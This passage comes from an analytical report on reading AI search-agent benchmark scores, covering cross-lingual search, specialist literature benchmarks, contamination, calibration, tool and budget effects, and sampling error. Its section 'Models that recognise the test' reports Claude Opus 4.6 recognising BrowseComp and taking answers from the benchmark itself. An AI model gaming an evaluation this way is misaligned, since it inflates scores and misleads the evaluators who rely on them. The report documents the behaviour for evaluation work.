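Translation cost the model 60% of its correct answers when it had to search, but only 10% when it had the documents in front of it. A rough way to split the loss is to treat a correct answer as the product of two steps, as in the four-step formula for a harmful project:

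P(correct) = p(find) × p(read)

The oracle scores estimate p(read) at 0.95 for English evidence and 0.85 for translated evidence. Dividing the search scores by these values gives a p(find) of 0.40 for English evidence and 0.18 for translated evidence. On this estimate, translation cut the chance of finding the evidence by more than half and the chance of reading it correctly by about a tenth.

The formula probably understates the model's reading losses. With oracle retrieval, the agent knows that every document is relevant. During a search, it sees extracts from relevant and irrelevant pages together, and it has to recognise a Korean sentence as a clue before it can decide what to look for next. Missing the clue is a reading failure, but the formula counts it as a finding failure. The table's middle row suggests that this happens, because the searches still returned 60% as much evidence as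 before while correct answers fell to 40%. Reading losses as large as those seen with oracle retrieval would explain some of that difference. So would the structure of the questions, since one missing page can make the agent fail a question that needs six.

The 15.18% also slightly understates the drop in accuracy, because it includes the 70 questions whose evidence stayed in English. GPT-OSS-120B answered 28 of those correctly, and 98 of the other 760 (12.9%).

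A model that reads translated evidence well still seems to have trouble finding it. With oracle retrieval, the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost only 4.7 points when the evidence was translated, half as much as GPT-OSS-120B. But when it had to search, its score fell from 38.55% to 17.95%. When Lu and colleagues also translated the question and instructions to match the evidence, GPT-OSS-120B's oracle score dropped further, to 79.90%, apparently because the model follows instructions best in English, whatever language the evidence is in.

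The size of the loss also depends on the language, and the amount of text available online doesn't fully explain the pattern. With search, GPT-OSS-120B answered 26% of the questions with German evidence and 17% of those with Swahili evidence, but only 6% with Chinese and 3% with Japanese. The writing system is a likely reason. GPT-5.4 had instructions to translate proper nouns, so a name in an English query no longer matches the characters on a Chinese page, while in Swahili it often survives intact. Results from BM25, an older retriever that matches words, fit this explanation. It returned about 6% of the Swahili evidence and less than 1% of the Chinese. (Each language has its own 69 or 70 questions, though, so small differences between languages mean little here too.)

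### The distractors stayed in English

Roughly 95,000 distractors in XBCP seem to have remained in English, since its description mentions translating only the evidence and an analysis of wrong citations refers to English distractors. An English query about an actor's father may therefore bring up English pages about actors' fathers ahead of the Korean page with the answer. If the distractors were also in Korean, the retriever would be less likely to rank them above that page, and the loss from translation would probably be smaller.

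The Korean part of the cross-lingual collection consists of 419 documents, each of which is evidence for some question. An agent that correctly guessed it should search in Korean would therefore narrow its search from a hundred thousand documents to a few hundred. On the real web, choosing the right language still leaves many irrelevant pages. For example, a German search for an organ builder returns many German pages about other organs.

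XBCP's set-up resembles one real situation, in which someone searches in English for something that only Korean pages describe. It is less informative about a user who already knows which language to search in.

The search tool may cause a smaller problem. In BrowseComp-Plus, a search returns five documents and shows only the first 512 tokens of each, to save money. XBCP follows the same protocol. If that includes the 512-token limit, agents see less of a document in languages that need more tokens to express the same thing, and part of the apparent language loss comes from text missing from the extract.

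### From pop songs to technical documents

Safety evaluators care about technical documents, but these benchmarks contain few. Only 20 of K-BrowseComp's 300 human-written questions are about science, computing or academic life, and XBCP uses general-knowledge questions from BrowseComp.

Some of the skills should still carry over to technical searches. Popular and technical searches both require an agent to choose a language, match a name across two alphabets and keep track of clues from several pages. An agent that fails at these tasks on K-BrowseComp will probably fail at them on technical searches too. The reading results should also carry over to documents in ordinary digital prose. When given all the evidence, GPT-OSS-120B answered 75% to 97% of the questions in each of the eleven translated languages, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger.

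Specialist vocabulary is a separate difficulty in foreign-language searches. German organ builders call the thin strip of wood that connects a key to its valve an *Abstrakte*, which in everyday German is a form of the word for "abstract". Someone who doesn't know the term won't search for it, and a translation program may get it wrong. A workshop notebook from 1890 contains whatever words the workshop used, but GPT-5.4 wrote all the foreign-language evidence in XBCP, presumably in words that other language models know well. XBCP is therefore a poor test of this difficulty.

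Benchmarks have done some testing of scanned pages and poorly indexed sources, but hardly any on technical material. K-BrowseComp leaves out downloaded files, and XBCP contains only clean text, but about 126 of HyperBrowseComp's questions involve a PDF, a book or a scan, and its writers deliberately looked for evidence that search engines cover badly. The low scores on HyperBrowseComp suggest that agents still struggle with such sources. But a question may combine a scan with a video and some arithmetic, and nobody has worked out how many failures the scans caused. Old German books are also harder for scanning software to read than modern reports, since many use a typeface in which one form of the letter s looks like an f. If the software misreads a builder's name, a search for that name may never find the page.

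Technical documents can be easier to find in other ways. Measurements and formulas look much the same in most languages, as do the Latin names of the trees used in an organ, and some journals print English summaries of articles in other languages. An English query can match any of these. Using a document is harder than answering a search benchmark question, which requires only one name or number from the page. The restorer needs every dimension on the drawing, and misreading one could ruin a pipe.

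### Is language still a barrier?

One view is that people who can't read a language still can't find some of the information written in it, even with an AI agent. When the evidence was translated, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered about a third fewer questions correctly, even though it made more searches per question. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, needed fourteen times as many searches with translated evidence to match its English results. The best model on CocoonBench, where the evidence is on the live web rather than in an artificial collection, still failed three tasks in ten.

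The other view is that the barrier is mostly a weakness of today's search tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 17.47% on the cross-lingual version of XBCP with BM25 and 42.29% with a modern multilingual retriever. Someone who knows that the organ's builder was German can also prevent the kind of mistake behind most CocoonBench errors by telling the agent to search in German.

The results fit the search-tool view better, at least for plain text in widely used languages, because agents lose little accuracy once they have the documents. Reading seems to be part of the barrier for Japanese, where GPT-OSS-120B's oracle score was 75%. Nobody knows whether the same is true of scanned notebooks full of trade terms. But weak search tools are a poor safeguard, because anyone can connect a better retriever to a downloadable model without retraining it. The developer's old test results would then be too low.

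A low multilingual score isn't good evidence of low uplift either, because people searching without the model face the same barrier. Suppose 10% of English-speaking restorers can find the German notes with ordinary search and translation tools, and 30% can with an agent. The agent fails most of the time, but it triples the number of people who succeed at this step. In the earlier example, where the documents were easier to find, the ratio was only 1.5. The evaluator's model, which scored 90% on BrowseComp and 40% on a multilingual benchmark, could therefore provide more uplift on the searches where it scores worse.

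## Interpreting scores on specialist searches

Technical documents can be hard to find even in the searcher's own language. Suppose the organ restorer wants to know why the leather on the bellows keeps cracking. The explanation might be in a museum's conservation database, a paywalled journal, or a chemistry paper that never mentions organs. The restorer might also find a forum post with a confident but wrong explanation. Researchers have built several benchmarks around such difficulties. The best scores range from under 10% to over 70%, and much of that spread seems to come from how the authors wrote the questions.

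### Databases, paywalls and unreliable sources

Many databases don't accept questions in ordinary language. *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), which describes an automated system for biomedical research, explains that most use Boolean logic, in which the searcher joins keywords with AND, OR and NOT. For the bellows, a query might be (bellows OR Balg) AND (leather OR Leder). Typing the whole question would probably return nothing, because no record contains all its words. A query without the German terms would miss every record that uses only those.

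In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 of their roughly 1,900 biology research tasks. They chose 43 sources using experts' suggestions and a language model's check of where the data in 1,000 recent papers came from. The database questions were among the hardest in the suite, even for models with web search. An agent has to pick the right record from several with similar names and then read the right field.

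Paywalls get less attention. In *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents search a collection of about 200,000 papers, all free to download. An agent that does well on SAGE may be able to read only the abstract of a paywalled paper. This matters less for users with a university library account, who can download the paper and give it to the agent.

Medical searches can go wrong when sources differ in quality. *MedBrowseComp* (Chen, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) contains 605 questions about 121 cancer drug trials. To answer one, an agent must look up a trial, pick the drug in the more effective treatment whose name begins with E, find the company that most recently won US approval for it, and give that company's opening share price on the approval date. Half of that task is finance, so even a medical benchmark can contain a good deal of trivia. The best system in May 2025, a deep research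 agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 25.5 out of 50 on a smaller set marked by hand. That score is now out of date, but one of the errors is still instructive. When asked how long a drug had exclusive rights to its market, agents relied on press releases when they should have consulted the regulator's official list.

LABBench2 tests judgement of sources more directly. Each of 150 questions names a study and asks why a panel of medical experts rejected it as evidence on some issue. Novices most need help with this because they can't easily tell a bad source from a good one.

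### SciExplore's four tasks

For *SciExplore*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 103 tasks that use scientific papers and 16 databases. They kept a question only if people with a search engine failed to answer it within ten minutes, and threw it out if a second answer also fitted. They also preferred obscure subjects so models couldn't rely on memory.

| Task | Number | Gemini 3 Pro, no search | Gemini 3 Pro with search | OpenAI Deep Research |
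|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an entry in a database | 39 | 23.1% | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| Identify a vaguely described paper | 32 | 12.5% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Supply a paragraph's missing references | 14 | 13.7% | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Build a table comparing many papers (cells correct) | 18 | 16.2% | 23.5% | 30.1% |

Search helped Gemini most with vaguely described papers, raising its correct answers from 4 to 17. On databases, it went from 9 to 13. OpenAI's agent could search the whole web but got no more of the database questions right than Gemini did from memory. The best database score, 17 out of 39, came from Tongyi DeepResearch, a much smaller model that anyone can download. An evaluator who looked only at overall scores would miss Tongyi's lead on databases.

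Tang and colleagues observed that agents often guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation. This works well if the guess is good, so a search score partly measures what the model already knows. Guessing may also explain why database questions with more steps weren't consistently harder, since an agent that guesses correctly can skip the steps.

Every system did badly at building comparison tables. OpenAI's agent found only 30% of the items that should have had a row, and filling in the other rows well could not make up for the ones it missed. But some failures had little to do with research. For example, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent laid out only 10 of its 18 tables correctly.

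### Searching for one paper

SAGE and AutoResearchBench each have 600 questions whose answer is a single paper, but scores on the two sets are very different. GPT-5 scored 71.7% on the SAGE questions. *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 9.39% on its questions, by Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model. Subject matter doesn't explain the gap, because AutoResearchBench is entirely about computer science and GPT-5 scored 57.3% on SAGE's computer science questions.

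The clues probably explain most of it. A language model wrote SAGE's questions from details such as the number of authors, the contents of a figure and the references that two papers share. An agent also gets the mark if the right paper appears anywhere in its answer or citations. AutoResearchBench, by contrast, is designed to make the paper hard to recognise. It uses papers with few citations, takes clues from minor details in proofs and appendices rather than from the main findings, and disguises the research area. It then rewords the clues to defeat keyword searches and removes any that aren't needed. In the organ example, a question in this style might ask for a study of an ageing material that cites a thesis on shoes and includes a sample from a building that later changed its use.

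Hardly anyone searches like that. A restorer who half remembers a paper usually remembers what it was about, so the 9.39% is a poor estimate of how often an agent would find a paper for a real user. The 71.7% may also be a poor estimate, since few people remember how many authors a paper had.

Repeated attempts make a model more likely to find the right paper. The AutoResearchBench Team reports on its results page that Kimi K2.5 found the right paper for 6.0% of questions in a single run, and for 24.2% in at least one of sixteen runs. The user would still have to recognise the right answer among up to sixteen different ones.

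Recognising the paper seems to be the bigger problem for agents as well. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, recorded every step of an agent's search on the 540 AutoResearchBench questions of this kind that have an answer. With short keyword queries, the right paper appeared in the search results for 476 questions, but the agent answered only 133 of them correctly. In 277 of the failures, it never looked inside the right paper, and in the other 66 it tried to but still answered wrongly. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent passed it over nearly half the time.

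(The 133 correct answers amount to 24.6%, but that can't be compared with Claude's 9.39%. Li and Zhao searched the full text of only 7,703 papers, half of which were answers to some AutoResearchBench question, along with the titles and abstracts of about three million.)

Making the agent read more didn't help. When Li and Zhao required it to look inside a paper before searching again, it made 27% more attempts to read papers, but most of the extra reading was in the wrong ones, and it again answered 133 questions correctly. On XBCP, the benchmark with translated evidence, agents mainly had trouble finding documents. Here they found the right document but didn't recognize it, so a better search engine would do little to help.

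### Searching for everything relevant

An agent can be good at finding single facts and still miss most of a literature. Suppose that eight articles explain why the leather cracks, that any one of them would be enough, and that an agent has a 25% chance of finding each. Then

P(finds at least one) = 1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%

P(finds all eight) = 0.25⁸ ≈ 1 in 65,000

On average the agent finds two of the eight articles. The same agent would score very well on a test that asked for the explanation and poorly on one that asked for the articles. In practice, the chances of finding each article aren't independent. An agent that searches for "leather" may find all the articles that use the word and none of those that say "collagen", so the real chance of finding at least one would probably be lower than 90%.

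The agent also has a harder time knowing when a list of articles is complete. When it searches for a single fact, it can check a candidate answer against the clues and stop when they all fit, but it has no comparable check for a list.

SAGE has another 600 questions that ask for the literature on a topic. Each target list contains two closely related papers (two points each) and the references they share (one point each). If they share ten references, the list is worth 14 points, and an agent that finds one of the pair and two of the references scores 4 out of 14, or 29%. GPT-5 averaged 26.3%, much lower than its 71.7% on single papers, although the two figures measure different things.

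On AutoResearchBench's 400 questions of this type, wrong papers also lower the score. The score is the number of correct papers the agent returns, divided by the number of different papers in its list and the correct list combined. If there are nine correct papers and the agent returns ten papers, five of them correct, it scores 5/14, or 36%. The highest average was 9.31%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeated runs helped less than they did in searches for a single paper. In the AutoResearchBench Team's tests, taking the best of sixteen runs raised Gemini's score from 6.2% to 12.7%, which suggests that each run misses many of the same papers.

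*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models as the standard. It gave seven agents each survey's topic and counted how many of the cited papers they found. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92%, or about 11 of the 53 papers in an average survey. Three newer agents, tested later, found at most 25.14%, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers, so more of them were wrong.

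In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the survey itself, which makes those results look less bad for the agents. The survey doesn't count towards the score, but a person who wants to learn about the topic could read it and look through its references, and that may be more useful than the papers the agent missed.

### Searching without knowing the answer's shape

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) set a harder and more realistic task in *INSPIRE*. They took 476 recent computer science papers and rewrote each as a problem without its solution. An agent had to search literature published at least three months before the paper and submit up to ten papers that would help solve the problem. It got credit for those that the original researchers had cited and built on. For the restorer, this would be like knowing that the leather cracks and having to work out that research on bookbinding might help.

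The main measure, nDCG@10, rewards an agent for finding useful papers and putting them near the top of its list. Each paper's value is divided by a number that grows with its position:

DCG = sum of [value of paper at position r / log₂(r + 1)]

nDCG@10 = DCG of the agent's list / DCG of the best possible list

A paper in first place keeps its full value, one in third place keeps half, and one in ninth place keeps 30%. If there are ten equally useful papers, a perfect list has a discounted cumulative gain (DCG) of about 4.54. An agent whose list has useful papers only in first and ninth place has a DCG of 1.30 and scores 1.30/4.54, or 0.29.

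The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.284. It found at least one of the useful papers for 72.3% of the problems. Among problems with enough useful papers to find, it found at least three for 32.1% and at least five for 6.7%. An evaluator would think much better of the model after seeing only the 72.3% than after seeing only the 6.7%.

INSPIRE also points to a different weakness from the one Li and Zhao found. The largest losses came from papers that never appeared in the search results, with smaller losses from papers that were passed over or ranked badly. The difference makes sense because AutoResearchBench's questions describe the target paper, while an INSPIRE agent has to guess which ideas might be useful before it knows what to search for.

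To reject an invention as not new, patent examiners need one earlier document that already describes it, but to accept it they must be reasonably sure that no such document exists. *Novel or Not?* (2026) introduces PatEx-Gym, in which agents search a large collection of earlier documents and relate what they find to the individual claims in a patent application. LABBench2's 121 patent questions are simpler, because the answer to each is in one particular patent. Web search and other tools substantially improved models' scores on those questions.

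### What a complex project needs

Few projects need every relevant paper. The restorer needs one reliable source for each problem, and enough other reading to notice if that source is wrong. Suppose the restoration involves ten separate problems, and the agent again has a 25% chance of finding any given source. The agent finds at least one reliable source for all ten problems about 35% of the time if each problem has eight such sources, but only about 1 time in 4,000 if each has two.

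So the same agent could be very useful for a well-documented project and nearly useless for an obscure one. Both figures are too low, because someone who notices that a source is missing can search again. Omissions that nobody notices are more serious, such as a later article reporting that the recommended glue destroys leather. An expert might suspect the glue without seeing the article, but a beginner probably wouldn't.

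Tests of coverage are the better guide for a complex project, even though most projects don't require full coverage. Single-fact scores are more informative about someone who already has a plan and is missing one measurement.

### Biology questions in a risk assessment

Developers already use some of these harmless tasks as evidence about risk. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes LitQA2, an earlier version of LABBench2's literature questions. Each question normally requires one particular biology paper. In the version with a search tool, the tool's collection contained all the papers in the question set, so it always included the answer. The model covered by the report, a coding model from Meta, did no better than other open models of similar ability.

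This is a reasonable way to compare models that all use the same tool, but not a good estimate of what they would find on the open web. The report also lists the test under "Formal and Tacit Knowledge". A question that a published paper answers can test formal knowledge, but it reveals very little about practical skill.

*AstaBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, is better suited to comparing models. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 2,400 research problems, including 75 from LitQA2 that test whether an agent can find the right biology paper and 267 requests for computer science papers. Every agent can use the same search tools, which leave out papers published after a fixed date. This makes it less likely that one model scores higher than another because it has a better search engine.

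LABBench2 can also help separate a model's ability to find a paper from its ability to read it. Its questions about scientific figures come in three versions, which give the model the figure, the whole paper or nothing. Models did best with the figure alone, worse with the paper, and worst when they had to find the paper themselves. Evaluators can use the gap between the last two scores to estimate what better search tools would add.

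### From harmless subjects to hazardous ones

None of these benchmarks directly measures search on hazardous subjects. TaxoBench, INSPIRE and AutoResearchBench are entirely about computer science, where most papers are free online. SAGE covers more fields, and GPT-5 found 35% of the target literature in computer science, about 25% in healthcare and natural science, and 19% in the humanities. Computer science results may therefore overstate how well models search in other fields. Tests of virology and laboratory knowledge are closer to hazardous subjects, but they measure knowledge more than search.

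The general skills should still carry over to some extent. An agent that can't use a mineral database will probably struggle with other databases, and an agent that can use it has at least learned to handle identifiers and filters. But the tests differ from a real attempt in ways that can make the risk look higher or lower than it is.

| Feature of the tests | Effect on the apparent risk | Reason |
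|---|---|---|
| An answer nearly always exists | too high | persistence pays off, and the agent rarely has to conclude that nothing is there |
| Authors prefer answers they can check | too high | conflicting or incomplete evidence rarely appears |
| Some collections contain extra target papers | too high | the right paper has fewer competitors |
| Most papers are free to download | too high | the agent seldom meets a paywall |
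| Subjects are harmless | too high, for models with safeguards | the model has no reason to refuse |
| Writers disguise the clues | too low | real users usually know the topic |
| Only papers on a fixed list count | too low | other papers might be just as useful |
| The score rewards full coverage | too low | one good source per problem may be enough |

AutoResearchBench is a partial exception to the first row, because 60 of its 600 single-paper questions have no answer. These questions matter for risk because someone attempting something harmful may be looking for a document that doesn't exist, and an agent that invents one would waste their time.

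The features that make risk look too high are a reason for caution about high scores such as GPT-5's 71.7%, which came from questions with guaranteed answers and papers that anyone could read. The other features make low scores less reassuring. For example, an agent that finds a quarter of a survey's references may have found the two or three that a beginner needs. Scores can also improve quickly. Ding and colleagues roughly doubled a small model's score on INSPIRE, from 0.082 to 0.166, by training it on examples of good searches.

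None of these specialist benchmarks is designed to test searches of foreign-language technical sources, and the multilingual ones contain too few technical questions to support a conclusion about such searches. Another public benchmark may combine technical and multilingual search properly.

Multiplying a model's multilingual and specialist benchmark scores would count some failures twice, because the scores aren't probabilities for separate steps of one search. For example, an agent that doesn't know the German word for part of a bellows has a language problem and a technical problem at once. If a model scores 40% on the multilingual benchmark and 30% on the specialist one, 12% is therefore not a reliable estimate of its score on technical searches in a foreign language.

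## Checking whether a score is too high or too low

Either score could itself be wrong. A score is too high if the agent got some of its answers without having to search for them. It is too low if the agent could have found more answers with better tools or more time. These errors range from a fraction of a percentage point to ten points or more.

### Answers the model already knew

An evaluator can start by running the same questions with search switched off. This gives the closed-book score, the share of questions that a model answers from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book results for six models on four older benchmarks, including BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. With four attempts at each question, the models got between 20% and 62% of the questions right at least once, depending on the model and the benchmark.

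Two models can have similar search scores but rely on memory to very different degrees. With search and four attempts, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73.0% of BrowseComp's questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 69.8%. Without search, MiniMax answered 44.5% and DeepSeek 20.4%. Subtracting the no-search score could understate an agent's search ability, because the agent might have found the answers it remembered. If MiniMax had known none of the answers, its search score would have been between about 28% and 73%.

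Switching search off is a better test of what a model already knows than leaving it on and hiding the evidence. LiveBrowseComp also let six models search BrowseComp-Plus's fixed collection after every document that supported an answer had been removed. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search. The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and lose their way when nothing confirms them. Alternatively, some agents may have remembered the right answer but refused to submit it without support. Under either explanation, 6.2% badly understates what the models knew.

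Some benchmark writers remove the questions that models can answer from memory. Aji and colleagues gave HyperBrowseComp's 500 candidate questions to seven models without internet access, and 121 of them were answered correctly by at least one model. The researchers dropped 77 questions, leaving 423. Two or more models had got 54 of these right, and only one model had got the other 23 right, but their answers seemed too specific for a lucky guess. If the 77 had stayed in and Gemini 3.7 Flash had answered all of them correctly, it would have scored 42% rather than 32%.

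An audit like this works best for the models that take part in it. Both Gemini models that Aji and colleagues later tested with search had taken part, and they answered 68 and 67 of the 500 questions from memory, while none of the other five answered more than 24. None of the GPT-5.6 models took part, so questions that only they can answer from memory are still in the benchmark. An evaluator testing a new model needs to rerun the closed-book test with it.

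Another approach is to ask about events after the models' training. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, written by AI agents, whose answers depend on information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 46.2% of the English questions with search and 9.0% without, and 38.3% and 14.0% of the Chinese ones. Some of the correct answers without search must be guesses, because DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in 2025, before any of the new facts, and still got 10.3% of the Chinese questions right without search. The agents that wrote the questions also ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, which may have helped it guess. The researchers plan to update the benchmark every year and drop any question that most leading models can answer without tools.

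LiveBrowseComp has 335 new questions, which people wrote about obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model answered less than 2% of them from memory. With search, eleven models scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions are probably not much harder in themselves.

Memory may not explain the whole difference, though. DeepSeek-V3.2's BrowseComp score in this comparison, 51.4%, matches the one its developer had published, so some of the older scores may come from more favorable harnesses. Recent pages may also be harder for an agent's search tool to find.

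Whether a recalled answer makes a score too high depends on what the score is used to claim. Someone restoring a pipe organ doesn't care whether the agent remembered the builder's name or looked it up. But an agent that remembers the casts of 1990s television series won't necessarily know anything about pipe organs, so a BrowseComp score that rests on memory is poor evidence of how the agent would do on other subjects.

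### Answers leaked onto the web

An agent can also find a benchmark's answers while it searches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this in six sets of medical questions, several of which come from exams that many websites copy. They checked each search record for links to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, for long stretches of text matching the question, and for pages that also gave the answer. A language model did the last check, and on one set it found 83% of the leaks that people had marked, with no false alarms.

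Suspicious links and matching text did not reliably raise accuracy, but pages with the answer usually did. On a set called MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch came across the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. It got 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the rest. If the leaked questions were otherwise about as hard as the others, the effect on the score is roughly

inflation = share leaked × (accuracy with leak − accuracy without)

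which here is 0.24 × (0.95 − 0.85), or about 2.4 points. The inflation is small because the agent would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. If it could answer only 30% of them unaided, the same rate of leaks would add about 16 points. Leaks therefore matter most on hard benchmarks. Gemini Deep Research is an extreme case of the opposite. It opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 exam questions, but its score was 99% with search and 97% without.

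The largest inflation Wang, Zhang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 with its score on the 77 for which no suspicious link came up, and those 77 may simply have been harder. The agent found the answer to only three questions, so copied answers can't have added more than two points.

### Models that recognise the test

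Claude Opus 4.6, as already mentioned, sometimes recognised BrowseComp and got the answers from the test itself. Anthropic improved its checks in March 2026 and corrected the scores of two models:

| Model and set-up | Original score | Corrected score | Newly flagged answers | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | marked them wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | blocked the leaks and ran them again; 8 still correct |
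| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | marked them wrong |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | blocked the leaks and ran them again; 5 still correct |

These corrections are too small to affect any conclusion about risk, but they cover only the cases that Anthropic's earlier checks had missed, and they don't separate test recognition from ordinary leaks. A developer that doesn't check could have a larger error. The usual signs of these problems are searches for the benchmark's name, or a correct answer that nothing in the agent's research supports.

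Running the flagged questions again is better than marking them wrong. Opus 4.6 could answer most of its eleven honestly, so marking them all wrong would have made its score slightly too low.

### Wrong answers given with confidence

A score can be accurate and still overstate how useful the answers are. Benchmarks give no credit for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", but a restorer who orders leather on the strength of a wrong answer is worse off than one who knows the question is still open. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had each agent on K-BrowseComp state how confident it was, sorted the answers into five groups by confidence, and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

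calibration error = sum of [share of answers in group × gap between confidence and accuracy]

Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets half of them right, then gives 40 answers with an average confidence of 30% and gets 30% of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 40 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0, or 24 points.

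GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on K-BrowseComp but a calibration error of about 32 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 30% correctly, but its calibration error was about 18 points. A user who can't check the answers might do better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because its confidence is a better guide to which answers to trust.

The measure doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident, but GPT-5.5 doesn't seem to give up easily. On a sample of 60 questions, it got 26 right and 24 wrong, and left 10 unanswered. Korean speakers with half an hour per question got 9 right and 7 wrong, and ran out of time on the other 44.

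### Weak search tools

A score can also be too low because the search tool doesn't suit the model or the questions. Aji and colleagues ran three models on HyperBrowseComp with each developer's own search tool and again with Exa, a commercial search service. They also tried Gemini 3.7 Flash in OWL, a program that divides work among agents with different roles.

| Model | Developer's own search | Exa | OWL |
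|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.15% | 26.71% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.53% | 18.20% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.68% | 22.22% | 17.73% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash is well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol when the models use their developers' tools, but Sol is ahead when both use Exa. Neither option gives both models their best score, so using the same tool for every model makes a comparison more consistent but can underestimate some of them.

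The type of evidence explains part of Gemini's loss. Exa supplies the text of web pages, while Google's search tool may give Gemini better access to recordings and videos. On the 41 questions that needed only ordinary web pages, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 18 correct answers to 16 when it switched to Exa. On the 45 that involved audio, it fell from 17 to 6. Sol's results don't fit this explanation as well, because Sol improved with Exa even on the 165 questions that involved video, from 32 correct answers to 47. OpenAI's own tool was probably a poor match for these questions.

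An evaluator who has only one score can look at the agent's failures. A better search tool might help if the agent never received the page it needed, but probably won't make much difference if the agent had the page and misread it.

### Small budgets

Allowing more searches helps some agents and not others. Lee and colleagues doubled the limit from 10 searches to 20 for two models on 100 of their questions. Gemma-4-31B's score went from 29% to 28%, and that of K-EXAONE, a Korean model, went from 12% to 16%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the number of searches is a weak predictor of success, and that keeping track of clues and candidates matters more.

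That conclusion may not hold for stronger models. On the 300 human-written questions, Gemma used only about eight of its ten searches even when it answered wrong, so in many cases it wasn't short of searches. K-EXAONE used 9.5, and GPT-5.5 came almost as close to the limit, but nobody gave GPT-5.5 the larger budget. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did meaningfully better on BrowseComp as its token limit rose from one million to ten million, mainly on the hardest questions. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit.

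A tight limit on searches and page visits can penalise a model for being thorough. EvoBrowseComp allowed 40 per question. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went over the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it went over on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored 16.5%, while its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 23.0%. A new model scoring below its predecessor is a good reason to check the limits. On LiveBrowseComp, which allowed up to 250 steps, V4-Pro scored slightly higher than V3.2.

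### Crashes and faulty questions

Technical failures explain some of OWL's low score. Of Gemini's 423 runs in OWL, 93 failed, most often because one of the agents took too long. Aji and colleagues counted all 93 as wrong, which gives 75 correct answers out of 423, or 17.7%. Leaving them out gives 75 out of 330, or 22.7%. The first figure is too low if Gemini could have answered some of the failed questions, and the second is probably too high, because hard questions take longer and are more likely to run out of time. Only rerunning the failed questions would show how many Gemini can answer. Aji and colleagues recommend publishing the number of runs attempted, scored, retried and failed, so that readers can see how much the score depends on how failures are counted.

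The benchmark may also contain mistakes. When people checked 400 of EvoBrowseComp's questions, about 12% had a factual error in the evidence, an ambiguity or some other fault. An agent that does good research on one of these may still get no credit. Automatic marking seems to be a smaller problem when the answers are short. Aji and colleagues had three other models re-mark 3,384 answers from HyperBrowseComp, and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

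### Results for older models

Published scores also go out of date. The newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.5 in K-BrowseComp's results and GPT-5.6 Sol in HyperBrowseComp's. Neither benchmark's results include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and Aji and colleagues tested no Claude models.

The size of this error is hard to predict. With the same average number of tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher on BrowseComp than Opus 4.5. But on EvoBrowseComp's English questions, Opus 4.8 scored only 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.6. An evaluator therefore can't correct an old score by adding a fixed amount, and should run the new model if possible. If it isn't possible, the evaluator should treat the old score as a rough minimum for what newer models can do.

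### Sampling error

Even a perfectly run test depends on which questions happen to be in it. The usual 95% margin for a score p on n questions is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Gemini 3.7 Flash's 31.68% on 423 questions, the formula gives a margin of 4.4 points, or a range from about 27% to 36%. For a single language with about 33 questions, it gives the margin of roughly 16 points mentioned earlier. Uzbek has only 19 questions, and Gemini answered eight of them correctly, so its score is 42% with a margin of 22 points. Because of the square root, halving a margin takes four times as many questions.

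When a model takes the same test twice with different tools, only the questions on which the two results differ matter. If b questions are correct only with the second tool and c only with the first, then

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 81 questions with OpenAI's search tool and 113 with Exa. The margin is largest if the two sets don't overlap, so that b is 113 and c is 81. It is then 6.4 points, which is less than Sol's gain of 7.6. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.5 points, and its margin is at most 6.9. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either change. K-EXAONE's improvement from 12 correct answers to 16 is much less certain, since the margin could be as large as 10 points.

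These margins cover only chance. A benchmark with a million leaked questions would have a tiny margin and a useless score.

### Reporting a range

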